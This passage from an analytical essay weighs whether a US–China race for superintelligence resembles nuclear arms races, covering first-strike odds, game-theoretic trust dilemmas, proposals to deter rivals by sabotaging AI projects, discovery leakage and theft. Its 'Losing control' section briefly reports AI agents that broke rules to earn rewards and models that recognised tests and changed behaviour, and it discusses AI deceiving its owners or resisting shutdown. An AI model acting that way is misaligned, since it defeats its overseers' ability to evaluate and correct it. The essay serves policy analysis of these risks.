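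The attacker would need nearly perfect results. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each. The attacker might use AI to avoid this problem by disabling something that every warhead depends on, such as the system that carries launch orders. But a single backup that the attacker missed could ruin the plan.

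The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites his argument but warns that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to launch in a crisis. The Cold War supports Fearon, because Soviet engineers found cheap ways to defeat Reagan's missile shield before anyone had built it. But they had four years to do so. If AI produced new sensors every few months, a rival might not have time to respond to one before the next arrived.

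### Would a race for superintelligence defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive. They argue that rivals who believed this too would keep pace if they could steal the American research, and otherwise might attack the project before it was finished.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this dilemma, and find fault with each. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centres and the power they use. Or its rivals might hold back from attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Success would also be dangerous, because the few people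 in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing to build AI and holding back as a game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 2, while the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine. They call this a trust dilemma, because each country wants to hold back as long as it has some confidence that the other will.

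The result depends on giving the lone racer only 2 points. A government that expected to dominate the world might value racing alone at 12, and it would then do better by racing no matter what its rival did. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they expect the lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

Their own example contains the strongest objection to their conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Going ahead then carries half the risk, so even a government that took the danger seriously would race. Stopping is safer only if an agreement can bring the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent.

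Katzke and Futerman think that governments could verify such an agreement, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI work. The second reason looks doubtful in 2026. Anthropic and Google use AI to speed up their research while also selling it to the public, and nobody can tell from a satellite photograph of a data centre which of these its chips are being used for.

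A race could also end without a decisive winner. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks critics of racing have paid too little attention to this possibility. Both countries would have spent heavily to reach a standoff like the nuclear one, with more dangerous weapons on each side.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

In a 2025 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence, because China would not sit idle while it was under way. They hope that fear of attack would stop a race early. Wang had told President Trump earlier that year that America must win the AI war.

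*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes too close to giving one state a monopoly on power. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training process, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

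The proposal resembles the preventive war that Truman rejected, and the paper cites Bertrand Russell as someone who considered such a war because he feared a rising rival. But in the 1940s a country with a nuclear monopoly would have attacked one that could not retaliate in kind. Under the proposal, the country behind in AI would attack the leader, and both would have nuclear weapons. Most of the proposed attacks are also much milder than an atomic attack on Soviet cities, since spoiling a training run need not kill anyone.

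Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would carry out these threats. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still take the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

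Such threats could also be difficult to use because companies are already building the data centres. Telling a rival to stop would be compellence, which Schelling thought generally harder than deterrence. The country making the threat would also have to know how close its rival was to success. American intelligence took almost four years to arrive at a roughly correct count of Soviet ICBM launchers, and progress in software is much harder to see. The false alarm over Soviet missiles led the United States to build more than it needed, whereas one under this proposal could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

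The paper's best defence of its proposal is that the alternatives are also bad. It argues that a voluntary halt would be ineffective without verification, since each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. This is a good argument for inspections, but inspections could support an agreement to hold back as well as a threat of sabotage.

### Copying, theft and discovering the same thing twice

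A monopoly on AI may be hard to keep because different laboratories tend to make the same discoveries. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the American government and withheld their methods.

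A defence already existed in the "post-quantum" encryption standards that the United States had issued, which were meant to withstand future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. The two companies had been several years away from switching to the new standards themselves, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the National Security Agency also told operators of national security systems that week to speed up their switch.

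This is good evidence against the idea that one AI developer will necessarily have a powerful discovery to itself for long. It is weaker evidence about countries, because both companies are American and neither has published the exact date of its discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far apart the discoveries were or how soon a Chinese company might follow, though the companies did warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The defence also protects only those who have installed it. Until its rivals do so, a government that knew of the weaknesses might be able to read some of their messages, which would be valuable in a war but not enough on its own to win it.

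Theft also spreads discoveries. The philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The political scientist Sophia Hatz describes his argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

Copying does not always close a gap. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best closed model's lead over the best model that anyone could download grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026.

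A technology also does not have to stay secret to shift power. Pruet and colleagues argue that general technologies have often changed the balance between nations more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude, helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine, a treatment for malaria, later extended the reach of European armies. The spread of a technology therefore does not guarantee that nations become equally powerful. But these advantages came from using a technology widely over many years, not just from inventing it first.

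### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for superintelligence would add a new risk, losing control of the technology, to two familiar from earlier arms races, losing the race and provoking a war. Earlier weapons sometimes surprised their makers, as the Bravo hydrogen bomb did in 1954, but no bomb could deceive its owner or resist attempts to switch it off.

Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them. A system may find unintended ways to earn the reward, or learn goals that produce good behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite AI agents that knowingly broke rules to earn rewards, and models that recognised tests and changed their behaviour. How far this will go is uncertain. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043.

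Racing makes the danger worse because teams can build AI faster if they give little attention to safety. If several teams judge the risk differently, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Aschenbrenner argued instead in 2024 that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government chooses to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

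Fearon is sceptical of the whole subject and asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as with viruses before modern medicine. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help us estimate the probability. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence the way the risk of igniting the atmosphere was calculated before the first atomic test. Arthur Compton considered a three-in-a-million chance the most that would be acceptable, and calculations put the real risk below that.

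People who raced in the past could say that building an unnecessary bomb or missile was far better than being defenceless. The risk of losing control of AI weakens this main justification. If the race itself might produce the worst outcome, racing is no longer the cautious choice, and a false alarm could do much more harm than wasting money. This holds even if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage because, as Mateusz points out, an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being a reliable tool for any government.

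### Belfield's advice and the use of nuclear history

Belfield concluded from the German bomb and the missile gap that AI researchers should check that there is a race before they join one, be careful when others insist on secrecy, and not give up their power as experts too easily.

Belfield wanted people to be highly confident that a rival was making an all-out effort before they called for one themselves. He suggested tracking computing sites and government spending, and watching for leading researchers who stop publishing. These methods have worked before. Peierls learned a great deal from German physics journals, and satellites ended fears of a missile gap. But nobody could have been highly confident about Germany in 1940, and Western governments missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme for almost twenty years. Belfield's rule would have prevented some needless races but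 delayed some necessary ones. It is most useful once a project is under way, when people have the most reason to stop checking.

His warning about secrecy is also well founded. Secrecy kept RAND's analysts from learning of the lower missile estimates, although secret sources later exposed the error. AI companies also keep important evidence to themselves. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The motive is reasonable, but removing the evidence prevents outsiders from checking how fast the company is moving.

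The record on scientists' power is mixed. Refugee physicists helped start the American bomb programme, and Wiesner's panel of experts rejected the alarm over Soviet cybernetics. But scientists had much less influence once a programme was well under way or a president had made up his mind. Szilárd's petition changed nothing, and Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against scientific advice. Belfield thought an all-out AI project could not succeed without leading researchers. This argument was strong in 2022 but weakens as AI takes over more of the researchers' work.

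Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI has many civilian uses, is harder to detect than nuclear weapons and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss and show why an old policy would fail in new conditions. For example, one of the works concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. That lesson depends on how governments behave and very little on the technology. But Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review shows how people use the analogy but cannot show how often it has misled them.
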